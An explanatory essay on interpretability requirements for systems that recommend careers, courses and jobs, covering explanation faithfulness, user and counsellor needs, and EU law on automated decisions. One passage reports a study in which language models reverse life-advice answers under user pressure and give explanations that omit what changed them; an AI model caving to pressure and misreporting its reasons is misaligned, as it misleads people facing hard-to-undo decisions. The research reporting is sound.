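# Interpretability requirements for systems that recommend careers, courses and other major life choices

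## What are these systems, and what does it mean to understand their advice?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that ranks or proposes options for a particular person. Most people know recommenders from film and shopping sites, but universities, recruitment agencies and public employment services also use them to suggest which course a student should take next, what a jobseeker could retrain as, or which vacancies are worth applying for. Some people act on the suggestion alone, while others discuss it with a counsellor, meaning anyone who advises on such choices for a living, such as a careers adviser, an academic adviser or a caseworker at an employment service. Interpretability is the extent to which any of these people can understand why the system produced the advice it did.

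Ana, an invented example, is 43 and has worked in a warehouse for eleven years. The warehouse is closing, and she asks her employment service what she could retrain as. The service's software ranks a care-assistant course first, and her caseworker advises her to take it. Ana has never considered care work, though she looked after her father for two years, and she does not want to work nights. Before she spends most of a year on the course, she would like to know why the software ranked it first.

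### Three kinds of system

The software may have predicted an outcome from a table of facts about her. *Lessons Learned from Development of a Software Tool to Support Academic Advising* (Mattei, Dodson and colleagues, 2013) describes a prototype of this kind from the University of Kentucky. A statistical model predicts how students with given grades will do in later courses. A planning algorithm works through the courses a student could take, allowing for uncertain results, and picks the next one that best serves the student's goals. The student then gets a paragraph explaining the recommendation. The sample paragraph gives three reasons for taking a programming course: it is the best one given the student's grades, it prepares for software engineering and discrete mathematics, and students with an A or B in an earlier course are more likely to get an A or B in it.

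Employment services use the same sort of prediction for profiling, which the OECD's *Statistical profiling in public employment services* describes as using statistical models to predict how likely a jobseeker is to become long-term unemployed. The score can determine what happens to someone. IZA World of Labor's *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* describes an American scheme that invited people with a score of 20 to a mandatory training programme, then people with 19, and so on until the money ran out. Profiling is now routine in Europe. The Brussels Times' *Rise in digital tools reshapes jobseeker services as EU labour markets evolve* put its use at 97% in the Youth Guarantee, the European Union's scheme for getting young people into work or training.

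A matcher instead compares a CV with vacancies or course descriptions to find the best fit. *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (Schellingerhout, 2024) presents one called OKRA, a neural network that treats CVs, vacancies and job titles as connected points in a graph. A language model first turns the text of each CV and vacancy into numbers. The network then learns which pairs match well from a large recruitment agency's hand-labelled data. It rates each match separately for the candidate and the company, since a good match for one is not always a good match for the other.

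The Austrian public employment service, the AMS, runs a chatbot called the Berufsinfomat, which answers questions about occupations, education and training. The Local's *How useful is Austria's new AI tool for job seekers* (2024) reported when the chatbot launched that it was based on ChatGPT, had no access to personal data and, in the service's own view, could not replace a personal consultation. According to the OECD's register of AI policies, it combines information otherwise spread over three German-only databases. AMS's *KP3 Bericht 2025* counts 122,150 answers for the year, when the service's careers centres held 42,605 counselling sessions. AMS warns users that they are not dealing with a human and that answers may be wrong.

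The Berufsinfomat informs more than it recommends. People ask general-purpose chatbots blunter questions, such as whether to quit a job or move abroad, and usually say very little about their situation. The kinds of system are also getting harder to tell apart. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model can produce the recommendations itself or only encode the text for a conventional recommender. Ana's caseworker could easily be looking at a score from a table, a match from a CV and a chatbot's summary of both.

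### Why a retraining course is not like a film

Somebody who picks a bad film loses an evening. They know that night that the film was bad, can rate it, and can get another recommendation the next day. Ana, by contrast, may retrain only once in her working life. The course takes months, and if it turns out badly she cannot recover the time or, in many cases, the funding. She will need some years in the job before she can judge whether retraining was a good idea. Even then she will never know how she would have done as a bus driver or a bookkeeper, so she can infer little from a tolerable outcome about whether the advice was good.

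This matters for research as well as for Ana. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff test whether an explanation helped by asking people to rate an item after reading the explanation, then again after trying the item. If the two ratings agree, the explanation gave an accurate picture. This method works for films, but Tintarev and Masthoff note that researchers who studied explanations for house purchases had difficulty finding out whether people would like the house once they had bought it. It is surely even harder to find out whether people would like a career once they had entered it.

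The best option also depends on what the person values, and the system lacks much of that information. When Mattei and colleagues surveyed students about course choice, more than half of those who answered the relevant questions had concerns that the model did not cover, such as how many projects a course involved, what the professor was like, and whether taking two courses together would make the term miserable. Similarly, the ranking ignores Ana's dislike of night work unless the service has a field for it. Mattei and colleagues concluded that their tool should support advisers, not replace them.

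A poor explanation for a film recommendation does little harm, because viewers find out almost at once whether they like the film. Ana has to decide before she can find out whether the advice was right for her, and the reasons she is given are one of the few ways she can check it.

### What the system is optimising

Every recommender ranks options by a measure that someone chose. Profiling tools, for example, predict long-term unemployment. Mattei and colleagues mention a program at Austin Peay State University that helps students choose courses partly by their predicted grades. Job-matching systems often learn from recruiters' judgments, and Schellingerhout warns that these are not objective truths, so a user who disagrees with the system may be right.

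For job recommenders the usual targets are clicks, applications and hires. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, point out that none of these is the same as the jobseeker's welfare, and they build a model of job search to show where they come apart. A vacancy has a utility U, meaning how good the job would be for this person, and a probability p that an application succeeds. Applying takes effort and rejection hurts, so a long shot has to be a better job to be worth trying. The lowest utility at which it makes sense to apply therefore rises as p falls. Call the job's utility minus that minimum its surplus, Δ. Whether the person applies depends on Δ plus a random element of personal taste. The benefit of coming across the vacancy is something else:

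Γ = p · σ · ln(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

Here σ measures how much personal taste varies. The difference is the p at the front, which gives more weight to a job the person is likely to get, even if both jobs are worth applying for.

In a made-up example with σ set to 1, a glamorous job with a surplus of 1 and a 10% chance of success attracts an application 73% of the time and has a Γ of 0.13. A duller job with a surplus of 0.5 and a 50% chance of success attracts one 62% of the time and has a Γ of 0.49. A system that ranks jobs by predicted applications puts the glamorous job first, although the duller one is worth nearly four times as much to the jobseeker. Ranking by the chance of being hired fails differently, by favouring jobs that are easy to get, whether or not the person wants them. Even so, in field experiments with the French employment service, Bied and colleagues estimated that ranking by predicted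 applications came fairly close to the ideal ranking.

Ana's course could top the list because people like her tend to finish it, because people who finish it tend to be in some job six months later, or because the region is short of care assistants. These are different claims, and only some of them bear on what she wants. An explanation might list her age, schooling and postcode as the factors that counted most. Unless she also knows which outcome the system uses to rank courses, she cannot tell what those factors counted towards, or what she has "a good chance" of.

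IZA World of Labor distinguishes profiling, which sorts jobseekers into groups with similar risk, from targeting, which means deciding what to do for each group. A high risk score might explain why the service offered Ana a course at all, but it isn't evidence that a care-assistant course would lower her risk.

### Where the reasons come from

A model is interpretable if a person can read its reasons directly from it. One example is a scorecard that adds or subtracts a few points for each fact about Ana, since her caseworker could redo the sum on paper. Another is a set of written rules, such as those the employment service in Catalonia uses to profile jobseekers. An interpretable model can still be wrong. Kern and co-authors, who compared the Catalan rules with statistical and machine-learning models, remark that such rules often codify an institution's experience while hardly anyone tests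 how well they predict.

No one can understand a large neural network by reading it, so developers usually use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has been trained. The method might estimate that Ana's work history raised the score of the care course and her age lowered it. The caseworker then has to worry about both the model and the method that describes it.

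Some designs fall in between. Schellingerhout calls OKRA inherently explainable because its design lets it separate what counted for a match from what counted against it, though he had not yet evaluated those explanations. In tests of an earlier prototype, he found that turning the network's internal weights into sentences lost a good deal of information. The difference between weights of 0.7 and 0.2 is plain, for example, but readers can easily miss it when the weights are described as "moderately high" and "fairly low".

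An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader. People judge plausibility easily, but they can rarely judge faithfulness because they would need to know what went on inside the system.

A chatbot's explanation of its advice can leave out something that influenced the advice. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, asked five language models 100 questions about decisions such as quitting a job, having children and moving, then pressed each model with a follow-up. In their sample exchange, a user asks whether to quit a job to protect their health. The model answers that it needs more information, and explains that leaving without a plan could add to the stress. The user replies that most experts give a different answer. The model then answers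 yes, and explains that chronic burnout does serious damage and that leaving may be the responsible choice. Both explanations are sensible, but the second doesn't mention the user's remark about experts, which is what changed between the two answers.

The models in that study are old by now. o4-mini mostly kept to its first answer, while GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat moved towards "no" in over 70% of cases when the user said they did not want to go ahead and asked for agreement. Some of that movement may be defensible, because a person's wishes are relevant to whether they should have a child, but movement in response to unnamed experts is harder to defend.

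Readers may not notice when an explanation is unrelated to how a system reached its recommendation. Schellingerhout showed 30 candidates, recruiters and company representatives both real explanations from a job-matching system and random ones. Their opinion of the system barely changed, and they chose the correct match slightly less often with the real explanations. The group was small, and its members were deciding on behalf of people whose CVs or vacancies they had only just read, so the result is suggestive at most. Still, it is a reason to be wary of judging explanations by how much people like them.

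### What an explanation is for

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Tintarev and Masthoff give the example of a system that recommends a film because people with similar tastes liked it, but the explanation shown to the user is that the film is a funny comedy. This is not how the system chose the film, but it may be what the user needs to know. How good an explanation is depends on its purpose, and Tintarev and Masthoff list seven purposes. Tintarev (2023) still used the same list in an inaugural lecture at Maastricht.

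| Aim | Purpose | What it could mean for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | The course came first on the predicted chance of a job within a year |
| Scrutability | Let the user tell the system it is wrong | The record shows no experience of caring, and she can correct it |
| Trust | Raise confidence in the system | A record of how earlier predictions turned out |
| Effectiveness | Help the user decide well | What the job pays, how much lifting it involves, how often it means nights |
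| Persuasiveness | Convince the user to accept | "Most people who start this course are glad they did" |
| Efficiency | Help the user decide faster | Her top few courses side by side on one page |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use | A short, friendly text in her first language |

*A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations* (2020) found that transparency was the most common purpose in the research and effectiveness the second. Many of the studies expected transparency to increase trust, but as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) observes, it may not when people cannot follow the explanation or dislike what it reveals. If Ana learned that the care course ranked first because it had places to fill, she would rightly trust the system less.

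Making an explanation more persuasive can make it less effective. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022) treats persuasion as mainly a benefit to the provider and notes that a persuasive explanation need not reflect the model honestly. In the before-and-after test, persuasion raises the first rating but not the second. If Ana rates the care course six out of seven after reading a warm description and three after a month of night shifts, the description persuaded and misinformed her. An effective description would have led her to rate the course three at first, and she might never have enrolled.

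The evidence for this conflict comes from low-stakes choices. *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013), a study of music recommendations, found that social explanations did little to help people predict what they would like. It warned that a system which pushes people towards things they then dislike may lose their trust. In Tintarev and Masthoff's experiments with films and cameras, tailoring the explanation to the user made it less effective, though it may have made users more satisfied. There is no obvious reason for the conflict to disappear when the choice is a career, and a mistake would take longer to discover than it does for a music listener, who notices within minutes. Mattei and colleagues designed their paragraphs to convince students that the recommended course was a good one, but the model behind them had no information on several things the students cared about.

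Trust, in this field, is a person's attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is acting on the advice. Ana may distrust the software but enrol anyway because the course is mandatory or because she does not want to argue with her caseworker, or she may trust it completely but not enrol because she cannot get to the college. The goal should be appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Measuring it requires an independent standard for which advice was good, but nobody can be sure whether the advice is good when Ana has to decide.

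## What do people and their counsellors need the reasons for?

The reasons for a recommendation can help Ana check that the software had her details right, decide whether those reasons matter to her, find out what would have led to different advice, and argue with the decision if she thinks it is wrong. They will not settle whether she would be glad she took the care course. Her caseworker needs the reasons too, because he has to explain the advice to her and defend it if it turns out badly. An explanation written for one of these purposes may be no use for another.

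### The person deciding

Ana knows her history better than anyone at the employment service, so she is most likely to notice a mistake in her record. It may omit the two years she looked after her father, or a caseworker may have ticked the wrong box for her driving licence. To catch such mistakes, she needs to see all the facts the software used. A list of the five most influential factors is not enough, because a fact missing from her file is unlikely to appear on it.

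Chatbots can also lose information from a CV they have read. *Let's Get You Hired* (Bhattacharya and Verbert, 2025) describes a chatbot that compares a jobseeker's CV with a job description, gives a matching score and answers questions about it. The researchers interviewed 20 jobseekers who had tried it. The chatbot extracted people's skills from their CVs correctly, but in longer conversations it sometimes answered as if a skill were missing. If that happened, one participant planned to point out the skill and then ask how it affected the chances of getting the job.

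Advice can be wrong for a person even when every fact behind it is right. The chatbot suggested that one man take a PhD to improve his chances of a senior post. He agreed that a PhD would be nice to have, but ruled it out because he had a family to look after. Because he knew what the PhD was for, he could weigh its benefit against family responsibilities that weren't in his CV. Similarly, if Ana is told that the care course came first because nearby care homes cannot fill their night shifts, she can turn it down immediately. If she is told only that the course "matches her profile", she may not find out about the night shifts until after she has qualified.

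People also want to know what they could change. A jobseeker with a matching score of 75% asked about the missing 25%, to prepare for questions about weak points. Another liked seeing which skills were essential and which were only useful, and wanted to know whether it was still worth applying if an essential one was out of reach. These are sensible questions, but they need careful answers. The score was the average of two ratings by language models, one told to act as a recruiter and the other as a mentor, so a new certificate might raise it without making any employer more likely to offer a job. If Ana corrects her driving licence and the software then puts bus driving first, she learns how the correction affects the ranking. She probably cares more about whether the local bus company would take on a 43-year-old beginner, which the ranking doesn't show.

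Finally, people need to know the reasons for a decision in order to contest it. One of the jobseekers who helped to design the chatbot had been turned down three times for a manager's post. The applicant wrote to the hiring manager on LinkedIn and learned that a recruiter had seen no experience of managing people. The applicant had plenty, as a senior staff engineer, but the recruiter had not understood what that job title involved. An applicant who is given a specific but mistaken reason can easily answer it, which a vague rejection does not allow. Ana would be in the same position if the service refused to pay for any course but the first on its list. The law gives some people a right to reasons in such cases, but Ana would need them to contest the decision even if she had no such right.

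Some objections are about fairness. One participant asked the chatbot whether a two-year break for childbirth would reduce a woman's chances. The reply showed no bias, and answers like this made participants think better of the system. But asking a chatbot whether it discriminates is a weak test. A better one would be to submit the same CV with and without the break and compare the scores.

### The counsellor

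Ana's caseworker can catch mistakes that she would miss. He may know that the college has lost its work placements, or that the local care homes rarely hire people straight from the course. He can only check the recommendation against this knowledge if he knows what it is based on. In *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2023), the two recruiters said they would always read the CV and the vacancy themselves, however sensible the explanation, and that a convincing one would only move the match to the top of their list.

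The caseworker also has information that the software lacks. To use it well, he needs to know what the software has already taken into account. Suppose Ana has a bad back. If the software has marked down the heavier jobs because of it and the caseworker marks them down again, he counts the same problem twice. If he wrongly assumes that the software has allowed for her back, he leaves the problem out.

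Then he has to explain the advice to her. The recruiters wanted material for conversations like this. One of them liked longer texts, if they weren't repetitive, because they gave her something to talk about on the phone. Schellingerhout and colleagues observe that recruiters could use some paragraphs almost word for word to persuade a candidate or a company. That suits a recruitment agency, which wants the match to go ahead. A caseworker should be more careful, because Ana also needs to hear the arguments against the care course.

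If Ana spends a year on the course and then cannot do the work, she will complain to the caseworker. In focus groups for the Canadian Career Development Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence in Career and Workforce Development* (2026), careers practitioners argued that nobody can hold an AI system to account as they can a professional. One group thought that counsellors should never leave a client's action plan to AI, partly for this reason. Robertson (2026), in *Integrating AI and Human Careers Guidance in Higher Education*, likewise concludes from interviews with careers professionals that they should remain responsible for interpreting what AI produces. A caseworker who accepts that responsibility needs reasons he can give to his supervisor and to Ana, and "the software ranked it first" is not enough for either. He also needs the time and authority to act on those reasons. An explanation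 may show him a mistake, but he cannot correct it if he has ten minutes per client and may not depart from the ranking.

### What candidates, recruiters and companies preferred

In a very small study, Schellingerhout and colleagues interviewed two candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives for about an hour each to learn what each group wants from an explanation. They found the participants through contacts at Randstad, the largest Dutch recruitment agency. The participants saw matches between candidates and vacancies with three kinds of explanation. One was a graph of the connections the model had used, for example from a candidate to an earlier job title, then to a similar title, and then to the vacancy. The second was a short text that ChatGPT had written from the graph. The third was a bar chart of how much each item in the graph had counted towards the match.

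| | Text | Graph | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Preferred, but wanted it shorter, with salary, travel and minimum requirements first | Hard to read without help | Close to useless, because it listed vacancies and people they did not know |
| Recruiters | Preferred, but disagreed about length | Understood it, but saw little use for it except in complex cases or to back up a decision | Wanted a ranked list of possible matches instead |
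| Company representatives | Needed several readings | Preferred, in a simplified version | Useful for checking that the model had ignored irrelevant details |

The candidates wanted to judge at a glance whether a vacancy was relevant, and much of what they asked for was information about the job. Salary and travel distance help someone decide whether to apply, but they do not show why the model picked the vacancy. The ChatGPT text described a strong connection between "user 4119" and the role of administrative commissioner, which tells an applicant about the model but is little help in deciding whether to apply. Candidates need both kinds of information, and a designer who supplies one may believe that it covers the other.

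The candidates suggested improving the bar chart by showing only their own skills. They could then see, for example, that their experience with Excel had counted towards a match but their ability to drive a truck had not. Someone who saw that a match depended on a skill they dislike using could reject it at once.

The graph probably deserves more credit than the candidates gave it. With some help, they used it to better understand how the model worked, and they began to doubt the recommendation. The path to the recommended vacancy ran through others that looked closer to the candidate, and they wondered why the model had not recommended those. That is a good question to ask before making a choice that is hard to undo. One candidate said the text, by contrast, would take away any doubts. Schellingerhout and colleagues point out that people's preferences do not always match their understanding.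 Here the less popular format may have made people think harder.

With two people in each group, any of these differences could be a matter of personal taste. The researchers had expected people who knew about AI to prefer the graph, but a candidate with a lot of AI knowledge preferred the text. The company representatives, who had no strong background in AI, preferred the graph. The researchers suggest that experience with charts matters more than knowledge of AI. They also chose the examples by hand so that all the explanations looked sensible. This was reasonable for a study of presentation, but the interviews cannot show which format would help someone spot a bad match.

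The four jobseekers who helped Bhattacharya and Verbert design their chatbot wanted a score for their fit with a job, the reasoning behind it, and advice on what to change in their CV. They also wanted to know how a recruiter would see them, and they wanted something like a mentor to help them prepare for interviews. They did not want flattery, and one complained that ChatGPT was too positive about CVs most of the time. Bhattacharya and Verbert therefore gave the chatbot a critical "recruiter", an encouraging "mentor" and a "moderator" that combines the two, each a language model with its own instructions. Of the 20 people who tried the chatbot, 13 valued having both perspectives, and nine of those found the recruiter's more useful.

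The 20 participants also rated the chatbot well above conventional hiring, with scores 30% higher for trust, 34% higher for how well they could act on the feedback and 40% higher for fairness. These figures are little evidence of what the explanations contributed, because the participants were comparing the chatbot with their memories of past applications and nobody tried a version without explanations. Their trust also depended partly on agreeing with the feedback. Most of them trusted it because it made clear how they matched the job, and this often confirmed what they already thought of themselves. Ana cannot rely on such agreement, because the care course came as a surprise to her.

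In Euroguidance's *AI Gives Clients What They Want but Not Always What They Need*, the career counsellor Tillmann Grüneberg argues that AI gives clients the quick, direct advice they want, whereas a counsellor would question their assumptions and help them tolerate some uncertainty. In his own small survey of 128 upper secondary students, about half had used AI for career questions, though mainly to look up facts. Grüneberg is defending his own profession, and he offers no evidence that clients do better after an uncomfortable conversation. But his concern also applies to explanations, because clients may prefer the one that lets them stop thinking about the decision.

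### What counsellors say about transparency

Counsellors have many concerns about AI, but recent research contains very little about which explanations they need. The Canadian Career Development Foundation and its partners surveyed 370 practitioners between October and December 2025, and held three focus groups with 38 practitioners between January and March 2026. In the survey, 95% were at least somewhat concerned about ethical issues in AI. Transparency was only one example in that question, alongside bias and fairness, so the result doesn't show how many of the 95% were concerned about transparency.

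The answers about trust are clearer. Only 1% fully trusted AI to judge a client's needs accurately, while 66% trusted it partly and 17% did not trust it at all. A counsellor with so little trust might want to see the system's reasons, or want no AI in the decision at all. One focus group argued that AI should stay out of career decisions entirely because these involve a person's values, culture and past traumas, an objection that better explanations would not resolve.

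The Canadian report recommends that practitioners and clients should be able to understand the basis of AI recommendations. This is the report writers' own proposal, not a survey result, and one of the organisations behind the report makes a careers chatbot. The practitioners were more definite about the role of careers experts, with 78% saying it was extremely or quite important that these experts develop and evaluate a tool before anyone recommends it. (The report's summary gives 86%, which does not match the breakdown of the answers.) Most of the practitioners were also speaking from experience of using general-purpose chatbots for paperwork, research and preparing for sessions, which is quite different from giving a particular client a ranked list of courses.

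Robertson interviewed eleven careers professionals at British universities, some keen users of AI and others cautious. They too mostly discussed generative tools, for drafting CVs, preparing for interviews and analysing the labour market. They treated the output as a starting point that a professional has to review, and they worried about invented facts and about CVs that all read the same. Robertson groups their comments into eight themes. One is reliability and professional judgement, but none concerns how a system should explain its advice.

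Finnish researchers were studying AI in career guidance before the current chatbots existed. In *Artificial Intelligence for Career Guidance*, Westman, Kauttonen and colleagues (2021) used focus groups and scenario work to explore how AI could support guidance in higher education, and noted how little research there was. They looked at guidance services as a whole and how these could bridge education and employment, a much wider subject than how to explain a single recommendation.

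Cao, in *Ethics AI and digitalisation in career guidance*, reports on a webinar that the Swedish guidance association held in March 2026. He writes that many practitioners want practical guidance and more confidence in evaluating the information AI gives them, rather than permission to use it. Explanations might give them that confidence, but so might training or an independent test of the system. The case for giving counsellors reasons therefore rests mainly on what their job involves, and much less on what they have asked for.

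### Would accurate advice be enough?

The Canadian practitioners' wish for expert evaluation fits the rival view that people need good advice far more than they need reasons for it. Most patients take an antibiotic without knowing how it works, and they are right to, because somebody has tested it. If the employment service could show that people who followed its recommendations did better than similar people who did not, Ana would be sensible to follow them even if nobody could explain the ranking. Reasons could even do harm, because she might reject a good course over a factor she had misunderstood, or the service might give up a more accurate model for one it could explain. One company representative in the co-design study held roughly this view and was willing to trust the model if it worked as intended, with a quick look at the graph as a sanity check.

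That attitude makes more sense for an employer than for Ana. A company that recruits regularly can see how the model's choices turn out and stop using it if the results are poor. Ana chooses once, so she has no earlier recommendations to judge it by.

The service could and should collect the evidence for Ana by following up the people it advises, but little evidence of this kind exists at the moment. The Canadian Career Development Foundation and its partners reviewed 154 sources and found that evaluations of earlier career recommenders typically had no long-term data linking recommendations to people's later careers. In one of the better studies they cite, a trial by Deshmukh and Bajaj with 5,000 users, a new job recommender raised applications by 41%. Another, by Jin, found a 35% increase in six-month job placement rates, which is closer to what Ana would want to know. The reviewers warn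 against generalising from either study, since each concerns one system in one setting.

Even excellent evidence would leave Ana with questions about her own case. Suppose the service had followed 1,000 people who took its top-ranked course, and 700 of them were in work a year later. She would want to know how many would have found work anyway, and whether she had more in common with the 700 or with the other 300. The success rate could be correct even if her record had the wrong entry for her driving licence and most of the 700 were working nights. An explanation of her recommendation could reveal problems like these, and she is well placed to recognise them.

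From the reasons, Ana can check whether the facts about her are right and whether she shares the system's aim. But she cannot judge whether looking after a parent really predicts success in a care job, however clearly the software explains that reason. Unless the service has tested its predictions by following up its clients, she has to take that link on trust.

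## What explanations does the law require?

In the European Union, two laws could entitle Ana to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data, and gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions about them. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation makes with the help of an AI system. Neither right clearly covers advice that a person is free to ignore, because both concern decisions.

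### The GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision. In the third, the authorising law itself must provide suitable safeguards. A public employment service would probably rely on the third exception, so Ana's protection would depend partly on her country's legislation. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data. If software automatically refused her a course because of her bad back, the service would need either her explicit consent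 or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The right to an explanation comes from Article 15, which lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), an organisation that takes automated decisions covered by Article 22 must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the consequences for the person. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much this required. The GDPR uses the same words for the notices that organisations must give people before there is any decision to explain, so some lawyers concluded that a general description of the system was enough in both places. Radtke argues against this reading in *Right to explanation*, because a request under Article 15 would be pointless if it only produced the general description again, and because an organisation can explain a particular decision more easily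 once it has taken it.

### The refused phone contract

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has since confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of the particular decision. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she could not be expected to pay.

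CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to disclose nothing more. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but not how it used those data to calculate her score. In October 2019 the court ruled against the company, but the company still gave her no more information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she had received enough information, so CK went to court again.

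The score that the company had disclosed to CK showed very good credit, although the operator had turned her down for bad credit. The Viennese court appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose at least the data it had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The company should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

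The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step qualifies, so most of the expert's list would be a poor explanation on its own. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the system used that data, though the release is not binding. A system's complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining it.

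The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It suggested this for "profiling such as that at issue". The GDPR defines profiling more broadly than employment services do, as any automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's work performance, economic situation or interests. A ranking of courses based on Ana's record would count as profiling. Radtke thinks that counterfactual explanations could satisfy the GDPR well beyond credit scoring.

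The explanation must be clear, and it must also describe what was "actually applied". "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it did not account for the refusal. The CJEU held that if the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one disclosed to CK, the company had to explain how it had arrived at the real one. In the terms of interpretability research, the explanation has to be faithful as well as plausible. Suppose an employment service used one program to reject applications and a chatbot to write the reasons. A clear letter would not meet the standard if the reasons it gave had played no part in the rejection.

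CK would still have trouble checking whether an explanation was faithful. Article 15 gives her access to her own data, so she can check the facts about herself, but other people's scores are their personal data and the formula may be a trade secret. If a company believes the explanation would reveal either kind of protected information, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. A country cannot make that decision in advance, so the CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. If Ana's employment service had bought its software from a supplier that kept the workings secret, she might see less, but the service could not use that secrecy as a reason to tell her nothing.

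### Decisions that a person takes with software's help

At an employment service, a caseworker often takes the final decision, so it may not count as "solely" automated. The CJEU dealt with a similar problem in 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court found that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract with someone. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) reads the ruling as covering any fully automated step that plays a determining role in the final decision. Many decisions still fall outside the ruling; for example, AlgoSoc would not usually expect Article 22 to apply if an algorithm flags possible benefit fraud and officials then investigate each case.

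Article 86 of the AI Act could fill part of this gap. It lets a person ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system, for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies when the deployer has based a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

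These conditions do not require the decision to be fully automated, so, as AlgoSoc points out, Article 86 can cover systems whose role is "merely advisory". Here, "advisory" refers to advising the official who decides rather than the person affected, a difference that is crucial for Ana.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Radtke concludes that the CJEU's judgment leaves Article 86 with less to add, since the GDPR already requires a comprehensive explanation of AI-based decisions, and that its main contribution will be information about the AI system's role. He sees no significant difference in scope between the two rights, because nearly every AI decision about a person uses personal data. He is right about personal data, but he does not address the GDPR right's limit to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Where caseworkers make up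 their own minds, AlgoSoc's account is more convincing, and Article 86 matters more than Radtke suggests.

### Which systems count as high-risk?

Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces Annex III, which lists uses of AI by area, along with the rules for applying it. The education entry covers systems that determine admission to a school, college or training institution, or assign people to one. It also covers systems that assess what level of education someone should receive or will be able to access, if this happens within or in connection with such an institution. Its other two uses are marking students' work and detecting cheating in tests. The employment entry covers recruitment and selection, including targeting job advertisements and filtering applications, as well as decisions about promotion, dismissal and task allocation. A third entry covers systems that public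 authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services.

None of these entries mentions career guidance or course recommendations. A system that matches candidates to vacancies for a recruitment agency fits the employment entry fairly well, since the agency uses it to select people. A program that suggests next term's courses to a student is harder to classify, because the student has already been admitted and the program does not mark work. It arguably assesses the level of education the student will be able to access, but choosing between two courses at the same level is not obviously such an assessment. Ana's course ranking fits the education entry even less well, because an employment service is not a college and does not decide whom a college admits.

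The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation in May 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft treats human involvement as irrelevant to classification because it does not change the system's purpose. Under that reading, an employment service could not take its software off the high-risk list simply by having a caseworker approve each result.

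The AI Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that carry out a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. AlgoSoc worries that organisations will use these exemptions too freely, because an exempt system also falls outside Article 86. Providers must document why they consider a system exempt, and national authorities can ask to see their reasons. But the exemptions are of little use for the systems discussed here, because they do not apply to systems that profile people, and software that predicts Ana's prospects from her record is profiling her.

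High-risk status also brings duties that would help her caseworker. The provider must make the system transparent enough for the employment service to interpret its output, and must supply instructions for use. The service must assign oversight of the system to people with the competence and authority to do it. These duties come closest to the caseworker's needs because they apply before anyone complains, whereas Article 86 helps only once there is a decision to explain.

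### When the rules apply

The GDPR rights apply now, but the AI Act's main duties for systems listed in Annex III have been postponed. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and older guides still give that date. In July 2026, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

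| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Now |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk classification and duties for systems listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for older systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |
| The same rules for other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

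The right in Article 86 probably cannot be used before December 2027, because it depends on a system being high-risk and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then. The Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, however, and none of the exceptions reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* covers Article 86. Someone could therefore argue that the right applies from August 2026 to any system listed in Annex III, and a court may have to decide.

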